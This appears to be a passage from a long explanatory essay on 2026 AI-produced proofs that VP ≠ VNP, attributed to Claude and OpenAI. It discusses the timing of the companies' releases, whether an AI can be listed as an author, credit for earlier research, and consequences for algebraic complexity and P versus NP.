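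Even if OpenAI waited 17 days to release the proof, its reasons may not have been strategic. Anthropic's agents finished the Fermat proof on 17 August, and the company published it 18 days later, on 4 September. OpenAI needed all ten days between discovery and announcement to rewrite its October paper. A new proof of VP ≠ VNP also had to be written up readably and formalized in Lean, and a company can release a paper before that work is finished if a rival publishes first.

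There is also evidence that the companies keep a stock of unpublished results. miho reports that OpenAI posted nine more papers on 24 November, which is hard to explain if it publishes each result as soon as it has one. Aaronson wrote the next day that he was "virtually certain", from multiple reliable sources, that the labs had at least one major unreleased result about algorithms that break cryptosystems. Companies have a good reason to delay such results, since publishing them could help attackers. A lower bound for the permanent poses no such danger, and the main risk in delaying it is that someone else may publish first.

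Rivalry makes that problem worse. Wright describes the dispute over the Navier–Stokes announcement as a new kind of scientific arms race, driven by commercial interest. A company that publishes four hours after its rival can still share the credit, but if it waits a few weeks, it looks as if it copied. The second company therefore has a strong incentive to publish within hours, whatever state its paper is in.

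Anthropic may also have hurried to publish Claude's proof, if people there heard in November that OpenAI had a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's September proof circulated among mathematicians before the company announced it. OpenAI denied all allegations. No one has reported that Anthropic heard of the November proof or hurried because of it, and the merge times would look the same either way.

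A joint release in November seems less likely. In October, the companies announced their results on the same day, and each may have known the other's plans because both had spoken to *Science* about them. In November they published hours apart, and OpenAI used its log to claim an earlier date, which would be odd if they had agreed to release together.

### Claude as the author

Claude's paper lists "Claude · Anthropic" as its only author and names no human. OpenAI's paper lists only the company. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a week earlier was credited to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, so Anthropic doesn't leave people out by default.

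Neither author line would fit the rules that most journals adopted in 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic publishers, said AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Springer Nature, *Science* and arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their preprints, ruled out AI authors the same year. arXiv holds the people who sign a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they produced them, and asks them to report significant use of AI. Under these rules, someone at Anthropic would have to sign Claude's paper and describe Claude's role in the text, which GitHub doesn't require.

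Mathematics has a precedent for a machine as sole author. Doron Zeilberger has credited his computer under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad since the 1980s, and in 1990 a journal published a short proof of Dixon's theorem with Ekhad as its only author. But Zeilberger wrote the programs, so readers knew to ask him about any mistakes.

The argument from responsibility applies here, because an author has to answer questions, correct errors and, if necessary, retract the paper. Outsiders can't question an internal research model, and Anthropic may replace it within months. According to Faisal, the company doesn't maintain the repository or accept contributions to it. A reader who finds an error can tell Anthropic, but no named person has committed to responding. OpenAI's signature is a little better in this respect because a company can issue a retraction, but the signature doesn't identify anyone who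 understands the proof.

Lean weakens this argument because readers don't need to trust the author's competence. But they still need someone to take responsibility for the choice of definitions and the account of who did what.

Accuracy, however, is an argument for listing Claude as the author. If Claude found the proof and wrote the paper, naming a human as the author would credit that person with work they didn't do. In mathematics, people don't normally become authors by suggesting a famous problem or telling a colleague to keep going, so Sumner's part in the August run wouldn't have made him an author. On this view, listing Claude is honest, and following the journals' rules would make the author line less informative.

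"Claude" is an imprecise name because it covers many models with very different abilities. The version that found this proof isn't public. Readers also can't tell from the paper whether a prompt contained a mathematical idea. If one did, the person who wrote it might deserve to be an author. Publishing the prompts would settle that question much better than any rule about who can be listed as an author.

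### Credit for earlier work

Claude's paper has a long bibliography, but it doesn't show where each idea came from. A model learns from an enormous literature during training and may reuse an idea without recalling its source. A human author can do this too, but usually knows the few people in the field who would notice the reuse.

Mathematicians had already complained about OpenAI. In August, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett) reported on the reaction to a release of ten AI-generated results. The release included the $n^2\log\log n$ bound for the permanent, but the complaints were not necessarily about that result.

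The August work on the zeta function followed a more careful procedure. Claude's subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found the result before. Two Anthropic mathematicians then worked out how it related to earlier research, and the company asked two outside experts to look at the paper. The announcement also credits the research behind the proof, saying that Claude combined work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper by Bombieri. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 describes a comparable review for VP ≠ VNP.

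Some mathematicians object to the releases themselves. After OpenAI's October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the company, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson compares this complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his strange identities. He notes that the group speaks only for its members. But he also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press the AI companies to behave better, and to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

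## Consequences for algebraic complexity

A lower bound for general circuits also applies to any other way of computing the permanent that a circuit can simulate efficiently, most importantly writing the permanent as a determinant.

### Permanent versus determinant

Suppose the n×n permanent is the determinant of an m×m matrix with affine entries. Each entry is a constant plus constant multiples of the $n^2$ variables, so it takes at most $2n^2$ gates, and all the entries together take at most $2n^2m^2$. Berkowitz's circuit then computes the determinant with at most $Km^4$ more gates, for some constant K. Since m is at least n, the whole circuit has at most $(K+2)m^4$ gates, and Claude's theorem gives

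$$(K+2)\,m^4\ \ge\ 2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ \ge\ (K+2)^{-1/4}\;2^{\,\frac c4(\log n)^{4/3}}.$$

Taking the fourth root only divides the constant in the exponent by 4, so Aaronson gives the bound on the matrix size as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), the same form as for circuits. OpenAI's theorem gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Mignon and Ressayre proved a quadratic lower bound in 2004, and Cai, Chen and Li extended it to other characteristics in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for the Permanent and Determinant Problem*. The quadratic bound remained the record until OpenAI proved a cubic one in September 2026. In October, Sheshadri (2026) proved a cubic bound in every odd characteristic in *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic, for Pfaffian representations*. The exponent is fixed at 2 or 3 in these bounds but grows with n in the new one.

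For small matrices, the old bounds are still better. With c = 1 and the other constants ignored, the new bound exceeds $n^2$ only for n above $2^{512}$, and $n^3$ only for n above $2^{1728}$. For the 4×4 permanent, whose determinantal complexity is 15, it gives about 1.5. The cubic bounds also have poor constants, but these are explicit. In characteristic 3, Sheshadri's bound is about $n^3/(1.1\times10^8)$ for n ≥ 6784, and it exceeds $n^2/2$ only for n above about 55 million.

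Sheshadri also proves a bound for matrices with entries of higher degree, which the new theorems don't replace. A polynomial of degree a in $n^2$ variables can have about $n^{2a}$ terms, so computing the entries may take more gates than the November bounds rule out. The derivation above still gives a superpolynomial bound if a is at most a small constant times $(\log n)^{1/3}$, but Sheshadri's bound, of order $n^3/a$ over the complex numbers, holds for a up to n/72.

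The new determinantal bound would not have been enough to prove VP ≠ VNP. A polynomial-size circuit for the permanent only gives a determinant of size $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is larger than the new bound. A proof that started from determinants would have needed a lower bound that exceeds $n^{c \log n}$ for every constant $c$.

Every formula is a circuit, so Claude's circuit bound also applies to formulas. It improves on the previous lower bound for the permanent's formula size, which was of order $n^4/\log n$ (*A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*). But this doesn't show that the permanent needs larger formulas than the determinant, because the best known formulas for the determinant also have size $n^{O(\log n)}$, as *Valiant's Permanent Contributions* (2011) notes.

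### What remains for Geometric Complexity Theory

If the permanent is only a limit of m×m determinants, the same construction gives a border circuit with order $m^4$ gates, and both papers also prove lower bounds on the size of border circuits. The padded permanent therefore lies outside the determinant's orbit closure unless m is at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$. A separation of this kind was the first target of Geometric Complexity Theory, but neither proof uses its methods. Fortnow wrote that he could not say what this means for the programme's future.

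The programme aimed to prove the separation by finding multiplicity obstructions, but whether these exist is still open. The border bounds guarantee a test polynomial that separates the padded permanent from the determinant's orbit closure, and this polynomial can be chosen to have a single symmetry type. For a multiplicity obstruction, the type would also have to occur more often on the permanent's closure than on the determinant's. A type could, for example, occur seven times among all test polynomials, five times on the determinant's closure and three times on the permanent's. Some test polynomial of this type can still separate the two, even though the multiplicities 5 and 3 give no obstruction.

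Much of the geometry is also open. In Sheshadri (2026), in *Determinant boundaries and gaps in determinantal complexity*, the subject is how much limits help. The smallest example starts from

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-w&v\\w&0&-u\\-v&u&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and a symmetric 3×3 matrix S with six more variables. If x is the column vector with entries u, v and w, then

$$\det(A+tS)=t\,x^{T}Sx+t^3\det S.$$

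Dividing by t and letting t go to 0 leaves the cubic polynomial $x^TSx$, which is therefore a limit of 3×3 determinants. Writing it exactly as a determinant requires a matrix that is at least 5×5. This is because, wherever the polynomial is zero, each cofactor of such a matrix is the product of one coordinate from each of two kernel vectors. Both vectors have a coordinate of degree at least 2, so some cofactor has degree at least 4, while the cofactors of an m×m matrix have degree at most m − 1.

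For every n ≥ 10, Sheshadri constructs a polynomial that is a limit of n×n determinants, but writing it exactly as a determinant requires a matrix of side at least 2n − 1. It is not known whether the gap can be more than linear. The question matters less for the permanent, because the new theorems show that its determinantal complexity exceeds every polynomial in both the exact and the limit versions.

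### Identity testing

Identity testing is the problem of deciding whether a given circuit computes the zero polynomial. This includes checking whether two circuits compute the same polynomial, because one can test whether their difference is zero. Expanding a circuit into its terms can take exponential time, but a fast randomized test evaluates the circuit at random numbers and checks whether the result is 0.

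Suppose we test the false identity $(x+y)^2=x^2+y^2$ by picking x and y at random from the integers 0 to 9. The two sides differ by $2xy$, which is 0 for 19 of the 100 possible pairs, so one random pair exposes the mistake with probability 81%. The probability that the two sides are equal at all ten of ten independent pairs is about 6 in 100 million.

By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if each variable takes a random value from a set S, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is 0 with probability at most d/|S|. The proof is by induction on the number of variables. The polynomial can be written as $g\,x^k$ plus lower powers of one variable x, where g has degree at most d − k and doesn't contain x. By induction, g is 0 with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If g isn't 0, what remains is a polynomial of degree k in x, which has at most k roots, so it is 0 with probability at most k/|S|. The two probabilities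 add up to at most d/|S|. As *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* explains, a small finite field may have too few values to choose from, so the values are drawn from a larger field that contains it. With integers, the intermediate results can become very long, and doing the arithmetic modulo a randomly chosen prime avoids this.

A deterministic test can try every point whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to d, since a nonzero polynomial over the rational numbers can't be zero at every one of them. But with N variables there are $(d+1)^N$ such points. Before November, the best deterministic tests for general circuits took exponential time. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas's 2021 lower bounds had given a faster test, but only for circuits of constant depth.

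#### From a hard permanent to a deterministic test

Kabanets and Impagliazzo found a way to reduce the number of variables by using a hard polynomial. In *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*, they showed that if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits, one can test formulas deterministically in subexponential time. The construction also works for circuits of polynomial degree. Suppose such a circuit has s gates, N variables and degree d, with N and d at most s, over the rational numbers. The test goes as follows:

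1. Choose k large enough that the k×k permanent needs more than $s^a$ gates, where a is a constant from the proof.
2. Introduce about $k^4$ new variables. For each old variable, pick $k^2$ of them, so that any two of these sets share fewer than log N variables.
3. Replace each old variable by the permanent of a k×k matrix filled with its set of new variables.
4. Try all points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to dk, the largest possible degree after the substitution.

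For step 2, one can arrange the new variables in a square grid and use the graphs of low-degree polynomials over a finite field as the sets. Any two different graphs share only a few points.

A substitution can turn a nonzero polynomial into zero. For example, $x-y^2$ becomes zero if we set $x=z^2$ and $y=z$. Kabanets and Impagliazzo's argument shows that the polynomial stays nonzero if we replace its variables with hard enough permanents.

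Suppose the polynomial did become zero, and replace the old variables one at a time. At some step the polynomial is nonzero before we replace a variable x by a permanent P, and zero afterwards. Now fix all the variables that don't occur in P, choosing values that keep the polynomial before this step nonzero. Each permanent from an earlier step then depends on fewer than log N variables. None of these appears with a power above 1, so the permanent has at most N terms and a small circuit. This gives a small circuit for a nonzero polynomial F that becomes zero when x = P, so x − P is a factor of F. Kaltofen proved that factors of low-degree polynomials with small circuits also have small circuits. So P would have a circuit with at most $s^a$ gates, which contradicts step 1.

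#### The running time

With Claude's bound, the condition in step 1 is

$$2^{\,c(\log k)^{4/3}}>s^a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \log k>\left(\tfrac ac\log s\right)^{3/4}.$$

It is therefore enough to take $k=2^{O((\log s)^{3/4})}$. There are $(dk+1)^{O(k^4)}$ points to try. At each of them, Ryser's formula computes the permanents in about $2^k$ steps, which doesn't change the form of the total:

$$2^{\,O(k^4\log s)}=2^{\,2^{O((\log s)^{3/4})}}.$$

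To see whether this is $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, where n is the length of the circuit's description, look at the upper exponent. For any constant b,

$$2^{\,b(\log s)^{3/4}}=s^{\,b/(\log s)^{1/4}},$$

and $b/(\log s)^{1/4}$ goes to 0 as s grows. Since s is at most n, the running time is indeed $2^{n^{o(1)}}$. OpenAI's bound also gives a test of this kind, with 4/5 in place of 3/4. In fact any superpolynomial bound that holds for all large k would be enough, so the particular exponents only determine how fast the o(1) shrinks.

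This test is impractical because, with all the hidden constants set to 1, the new variables outnumber the circuit's gates unless the circuit has more than $2^{256}$ gates. The argument also needs extra care in characteristic p, where Kaltofen's theorem may only give a circuit for a power of the factor. If the lower bound for the permanent were exponential, k would only have to be a power of log s, and the test would take quasi-polynomial time.

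The points in step 4 depend on the circuit's size and degree but not on its gates, so the test also produces a list of matrices that exposes every small circuit for the permanent. A correct circuit C must satisfy the expansion along the first row,

$$C(X)=x_{11}C(X_1)+\dots+x_{1n}C(X_n),$$

where $X_j$ is the matrix X without its first row and jth column, padded to the right size. If C has polynomial size and degree, Claude's theorem implies that for large n it doesn't compute the permanent. This identity, or the corresponding one for a smaller matrix, must then fail. One of the test points shows the failure, so C gives the wrong answer for that matrix or for one of the smaller matrices in its expansion. The complete list has $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ matrices. Researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory hope for explicit lists of polynomial length, which would require a much faster test.

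#### The converse theorem

Kabanets and Impagliazzo are better known for a result in the opposite direction. They showed that a fast deterministic identity test would imply a new lower bound, either for Boolean circuits solving some very hard problems or for arithmetic circuits computing the permanent. Since the bound for the permanent has now been proved, the theorem no longer implies anything new about Boolean circuits.

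The same has happened to the main result of *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, which proves unconditionally that at least one of two lower bounds holds. One is Boolean, and the other is a version of Valiant's conjecture over the integers in which circuits can use only the constants 1 and −1. The paper shows that this version follows from VP ≠ VNP over any single field, so it is now a theorem.

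### Lower bounds for algebraic proofs

The November theorem also has a consequence for proof complexity, which studies how long proofs have to be. In Grochow and Pitassi, in *Circuit Complexity, Proof Complexity and Polynomial Identity Testing*, the proofs are arithmetic circuits. To prove that the equations $f_1=0,\dots,f_r=0$ have no common solution, one gives a circuit C with

$$C(x,0,\dots,0)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad C(x,f_1(x),\dots,f_r(x))=1.$$

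At a common solution, the circuit would have to equal both 0 and 1. For example, the circuit $C=y_1+y_2$ proves that the equations x = 0 and 1 − x = 0 have no common solution, because x + (1 − x) = 1. A randomized algorithm can efficiently check a proof by testing two identities.

Grochow and Pitassi showed that a superpolynomial lower bound on the size of these proofs, for any Boolean tautologies, would imply VP ≠ VNP. The converse also holds for the formulas that Santhanam and Tzameret later constructed, so the November result implies that these formulas have no polynomial-size proofs in this system. However, Santhanam and Tzameret constructed them for this purpose, and the result does not give such a bound for more natural tautologies.

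### Quasi-polynomial and exponential size

VQP is defined like VP, except that circuits may have quasi-polynomial size, at most $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for some fixed k and all large n. Valiant's extended hypothesis is that the permanent lies outside VQP too. The November theorems don't prove this, since their lower bounds are only quasi-polynomial. Proving the hypothesis requires a lower bound that exceeds $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for every k.

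With quasi-polynomial bounds, it no longer matters whether we measure circuit size or determinant size, because a circuit of size $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for the permanent becomes a determinant of side $2^{O((\log n)^{k+1})}$, which is still quasi-polynomial. The extended hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that the permanent is not a determinant of quasi-polynomial size. This stronger form of the permanent versus determinant problem remains open, so geometric methods could still contribute to it.

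An exponential lower bound for general circuits is further away. As explained above, it would speed up identity testing. It would also clarify the algebraic natural proofs barrier. If the m×m permanent needs $2^{m^\varepsilon}$ gates for some ε > 0, no nonzero test polynomial with a small circuit vanishes on all of VNP. Any efficient test that vanishes on VP would then separate the two classes.

The best upper bound, about $2^n$, might not be optimal either. Björklund, Kaski and colleagues study a tensor with one term for every way of splitting 3d elements into three sets of size d in *Kronecker Scaling of Tensors with Applications to Arithmetic Circuits and Algorithms*. For d = 1, the tensor has six terms and is the 3×3 permanent. If the tensor's rank is low enough for some large constant d, the permanent has circuits exponentially smaller than those from Ryser's formula. The smaller circuits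 could still be exponentially large, so this wouldn't contradict the usual conjecture.

### Follow-up results

As of 5 December, nobody appears to have published a larger lower bound for the permanent. One possible application is samueleverett01's GitHub project *bss-permanent-separations*, which contains mostly AI-written proofs with a Lean formalization. The proofs separate several complexity classes for machines that calculate with exact real numbers. One result is that $\mathrm{NP}_{\mathbb R}$, the real-number version of NP, differs from $\mathrm{PAR}_{\mathbb R}$, the class for parallel computation in polynomial time. The project's description mentions the permanent but not which lower bound the proofs use, so they may not depend on the November theorems.

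VP ≠ VNP has no direct consequences for matrix multiplication or the Fourier transform, the subjects of OpenAI's related lower bounds of 24 November, because both problems have polynomial-size circuits. Aaronson reports that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 and that the Fourier transform of N numbers needs $N(\log N)^{1/2+o(1)}$ linear gates. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the matrix multiplication bound holds for arithmetic circuits over any field.

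These results also answer a question from an earlier paper. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* asks for an explicit polynomial in t variables over a finite field, with degree at most polynomial in t, that needs more than order t log t gates, and describes this as beyond current techniques. The permanent is now an example in odd characteristic, and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is an example in characteristic 2. The permanent has $t=n^2$ variables, so Claude's bound becomes $2^{c'(\log t)^{4/3}}$, where c′ is about 40% of c.

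The matrix multiplication bound provides an example that is easy to compute. The polynomial

$$\operatorname{tr}(ABC)=\sum_{i,j,k}a_{ij}b_{jk}c_{ki}$$

has degree 3, and its derivatives with respect to the entries of C are the entries of the product AB. By Baur and Strassen's construction, computing this one polynomial takes at least a constant fraction of the gates needed to multiply two matrices. With $t=3n^2$ variables, that is about $t^{9/8}$ gates.

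## What the result means for P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A filled-in sudoku is such a proof, since anyone can quickly check that it follows the rules. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are equal.

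The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) traces the P versus NP problem to a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Stephen Cook posed the modern problem in 1971, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP.

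Valiant's question has a similar form but differs in almost every detail:

| | P versus NP | VP versus VNP |
|---|---|---|
| What one computes | Yes-or-no answers about strings of bits | Polynomials |
| Allowed steps | Any operations on bits | Addition and multiplication |
| The harder class | Does a solution exist? | Add up a polynomial over all 0/1 choices |
| Different sizes | One algorithm for all of them | A separate circuit for each |

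As Naru News points out, mathematicians know how to derive an algebraic lower bound from a Boolean one, but not the reverse.

### Bürgisser's theorem

In 2000 Bürgisser proved that if VP = VNP, then Boolean circuits of polynomial size, with depth at most a fixed power of log n, can solve every problem in NP. They can also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions with any fixed number of alternations between "is there an x" and "for all y". Most researchers believe such circuits can't do either. The theorem needs no further assumption over finite fields, but in characteristic 0 it assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

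The difficulty in characteristic 0 is that an arithmetic circuit may use arbitrary complex constants, which a Boolean circuit can't store. Bürgisser's proof replaces them by whole numbers modulo a prime. For example, the circuit

$$(x+iy)(x-iy)=x^2+y^2$$

uses the constant i, whose square is −1. Modulo 5, the number 2 can take its place, because 2² = 4 = −1. If x and y are both 1, the new circuit gives (1+2)(1−2) = −3, which is 2 modulo 5. That is the right answer, and for inputs 0 and 1 the remainder always is, since $x^2+y^2$ is then at most 2. Modulo 7 the trick fails, because no square is −1 there.

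For the permanent, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the n×n permanent has a polynomial-size circuit over the complex numbers. Treat its constants as unknowns. The requirement that the circuit computes the permanent becomes a system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, and this system has a complex solution.
2. By the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the system then also has a solution modulo some prime p that is larger than n! but has only polynomially many digits. Without the hypothesis, the known theorems about primes allow p to have exponentially many digits.
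3. The permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s is at most n!, so its remainder modulo p is the permanent itself.
4. A Boolean circuit can add and multiply modulo p. Replacing every gate in this way, after depth reduction, gives a shallow Boolean circuit of polynomial size for the permanent of 0/1 matrices.

Valiant had shown that computing this permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Counting the solutions also shows whether there are any, so the circuits solve every problem in NP. By Toda's theorem, they also solve the problems in the rest of the polynomial hierarchy.

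The contrapositive of the theorem gives a route to Valiant's conjecture: if some NP problem has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then VP ≠ VNP. Plain P ≠ NP would not have been enough, because the prime and the constants in the argument depend on n, and there may be no algorithm that finds them. It is conceivable that every NP problem has small circuits but that no single algorithm can construct them for all n. In that case P ≠ NP would be true, but Bürgisser's theorem would not settle whether VP ≠ VNP.

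Bürgisser's theorem may no longer need to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis in characteristic 0. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians use that name for more than one statement, and Bürgisser's argument uses the version for Dedekind zeta functions of number fields. If the proof covers that version, his theorem holds unconditionally.

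But the theorem hardly matters for P versus NP now. It assumes VP = VNP, which is false, so it has no further consequences for Boolean circuits. For over two decades it was evidence for Valiant's conjecture. It also explains why researchers expected the algebraic question to be settled first, since a proof that NP lacks small circuits would also have proved VP ≠ VNP, at least under the Riemann assumption.

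### Why the converse doesn't follow

An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to be right for 0s and 1s. Multiplying the permanent by one extra factor shows how large this difference can be. Consider

$$(a_{11}^2-a_{11})\cdot\operatorname{per}(A).$$

For every matrix of 0s and 1s, this polynomial is 0, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. A Boolean circuit for these values can therefore output 0 on every input. But an arithmetic circuit for the polynomial must be large. Setting $a_{11}=2$ and the rest of the first row to 0 turns the polynomial into four times the permanent of the remaining (n−1)×(n−1) matrix. Outside characteristic 2 we can divide by 4, so the November lower bounds apply.

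Of course, nobody would try to prove P ≠ NP with a function that is always 0. The same difference affects the permanent itself, though. Boolean gates have arithmetic counterparts:

$$\text{NOT }x\to 1-x,\qquad x\text{ AND }y\to xy,\qquad x\text{ OR }y\to x+y-xy.$$

Suppose that small Boolean circuits could compute the binary digits of the permanent of every 0/1 matrix. We could translate each gate by these rules, multiply each digit by the right power of 2, and add the results. This would give a polynomial-size arithmetic circuit over the rational numbers that outputs the correct permanent for every 0/1 matrix.

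This wouldn't contradict the November theorems. They only imply that for large n the circuit computes some other polynomial, and therefore gives wrong answers for some matrices with other entries. Such deviations arise easily. The expressions "a OR (b AND c)" and "(a OR b) AND (a OR c)" always have the same truth value, but they translate into

$$a+bc-abc\qquad\text{and}\qquad(a+b-ab)(a+c-ac).$$

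For a = 2 and b = c = 0, these give 2 and 4.

A Boolean result about the permanent would require ruling out small arithmetic circuits that need only be correct on 0/1 matrices. That theorem would be much stronger than what either company proved, and it would immediately imply that the counting problems have no small Boolean circuits.

Boolean circuits can also use non-algebraic information about numbers, such as their last digits. For a matrix of whole numbers, the permanent and the determinant are both even or both odd, so Gaussian elimination modulo 2 gives the last binary digit of the permanent. Valiant found a polynomial-time method for the last k binary digits, for any fixed k. These methods give too few digits to determine the whole permanent, which can have about n log n binary digits for an n × n matrix. An arithmetic circuit over the complex numbers has no operation that extracts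 a digit, so the November proofs didn't have to consider shortcuts of this kind.

### The Boolean analogue

Fortnow explains that, despite the names, the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP differs from P ≠ NP. VNP corresponds to #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of functions that count the solutions of an NP problem. VP corresponds to polynomial-size circuits of depth O(log² n), with a separate circuit for each input length, because every VP circuit can be made shallow. The counterpart is therefore the claim that AND-OR-NOT circuits of this size and depth can't compute all #P functions.

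Fortnow calls this weaker than the statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, though it would still be a major separation. It is weaker both because counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists and because shallow circuits can do no more than circuits of any depth.

| Statement | Status | Would it prove P ≠ NP? |
|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved in November 2026 | No |
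| Polynomial-size circuits of depth O(log² n) can't compute all #P functions | Open | No |
| Some NP problem has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits | Open | Yes |

The statement in the second row would leave P = NP possible because counting solutions can be harder than finding one. In the earlier example of workers and jobs, an algorithm can quickly decide whether every worker can get a different job, but counting the ways to do it means computing a permanent, which is as hard as any problem in #P. If P = NP, a theorem of Stockmeyer gives fast approximate counts for every NP problem, but nobody knows how to get exact counts from that assumption.

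As far as anyone knows, P could equal NP while exact permanents remain hard to compute. Gil (2026) overlooks this in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*. He correctly explains that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits can't compute the permanent, but then concludes that P = NP would require a trick for computing permanents with AND, OR and NOT. Such a trick would follow from the stronger assumption that all #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms.

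VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply the statement in the second row, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow illustrates this by comparing a problem about each kind of circuit. Deciding whether any input makes an AND of ORs true is NP-complete, even though such a Boolean circuit has only depth 2, but deciding whether a VP circuit of any depth computes a nonzero polynomial is easy with randomness, as described in the section on identity testing.

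The smallest example is "x AND NOT x", which is never true. Its translation is $x(1-x)$, which is 0 for $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ but −6 for $x = 3$. A randomized zero test correctly finds that the polynomial isn't zero, but this doesn't tell us whether the formula can be true. If we could replace every $x^2$ by $x$ inside a circuit, the polynomial would become zero exactly when the formula is never true. In this example, $x(1-x)=x-x^2$ would become 0. But a fast way to do this for every circuit would give a fast randomized algorithm for satisfiability, and hence for every problem in NP.

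Fortnow's comparison shows that arithmetic circuits are easier to analyse, though it doesn't prove that Boolean circuits are more powerful. Ease of analysis matters because a lower bound proof has to analyse every small circuit in some way. Depth reduction also makes arithmetic circuits easier to analyse, but it relies on the degree, and Boolean circuits have no comparable quantity. Whether every polynomial-size Boolean circuit can be made shallow is a major open question. A proof method that uses the degree or the rank of a polynomial therefore has no obvious Boolean version.

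### How far away is a proof of P ≠ NP?

Fortnow and Aaronson agree on what VP ≠ VNP implies, but they draw very different conclusions about what comes next.

Fortnow was pessimistic before the result and remained so after it. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), he wrote that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by humans, machines or both together. His main argument was that polynomial-time algorithms can work in ways that make no apparent sense. Gasarch had given him an example for the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all connected to each other. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of the network's matrix and looks for two primes p and q such that the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, however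 strange.

The variety of possible algorithms can't by itself be the reason that P versus NP is out of reach. Arithmetic circuits can also be arbitrarily strange, and until November nobody could rule out a bizarre polynomial-size circuit for the permanent. The two November proofs rule out all such circuits. They are a better counterexample than Turing's proof about the halting problem, which one commenter raised because it is simple and also rules out infinitely many algorithms at once. Another commenter replied that Turing's task was much easier because he didn't have to deal with a time limit.

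Fortnow's other argument has held up better. He wrote that researchers can handle general polynomial-time algorithms only by simulating them, and that other approaches fall far short of the full power of polynomial time. In November he judged that VP ≠ VNP had not changed this, because it provides no technique that can handle the full power of computation. He concluded that, for now, P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". 张 quotes the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade as saying, similarly, that the classical problem still needs new mathematical methods.

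Aaronson is more optimistic, but he made two separate judgements. In the first, on 24 November, he replied to a question from the physicist Daniel Harlow that his confidence that P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96%.

This small change can be explained without assuming that the new methods apply to Boolean circuits. Suppose someone gives P = NP a probability of 5%, including 1% for the case in which VP = VNP as well. The November proofs rule out that case, which leaves P = NP with a probability of 4/99, or about 4%. The assumed overlap is reasonable because, by Bürgisser's theorem, VP = VNP would have given every NP problem small circuits. Aaronson didn't explain his number this way, and he may have meant only that he was slightly more confident that P ≠ NP.

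On 24 November, Aaronson considered times from the next day to a year away for a proof of P ≠ NP, and wrote that nobody knows when one will come. OpenAI then published its lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, and on 25 November he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. The matrix multiplication result surprised him most, because he had never expected any lower bound above exponent 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

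He had apparently named VP ≠ VNP in advance as a result that would affect his view. According to 凤凰网, he said in an interview a few days earlier that he would be readier to believe AI was about to settle P ≠ NP if he saw a proof that the permanent needs superpolynomially many operations. The article gives his words in Chinese and doesn't identify the interview, so his exact wording is uncertain. If the paraphrase is accurate, he chose the criterion before seeing the result, which makes his change of mind more credible. But the criterion was about what AI can do, and he didn't suggest that a lower bound for the permanent would imply anything about NP.

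Some evidence weighs against expecting a proof soon. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that Aaronson said on a podcast that both OpenAI and Anthropic were working on P versus NP with their strongest internal models and hadn't succeeded. The article appeared on 9 November, three days after the date OpenAI gives for its proof of VP ≠ VNP, so the podcast may describe the situation before that proof existed.

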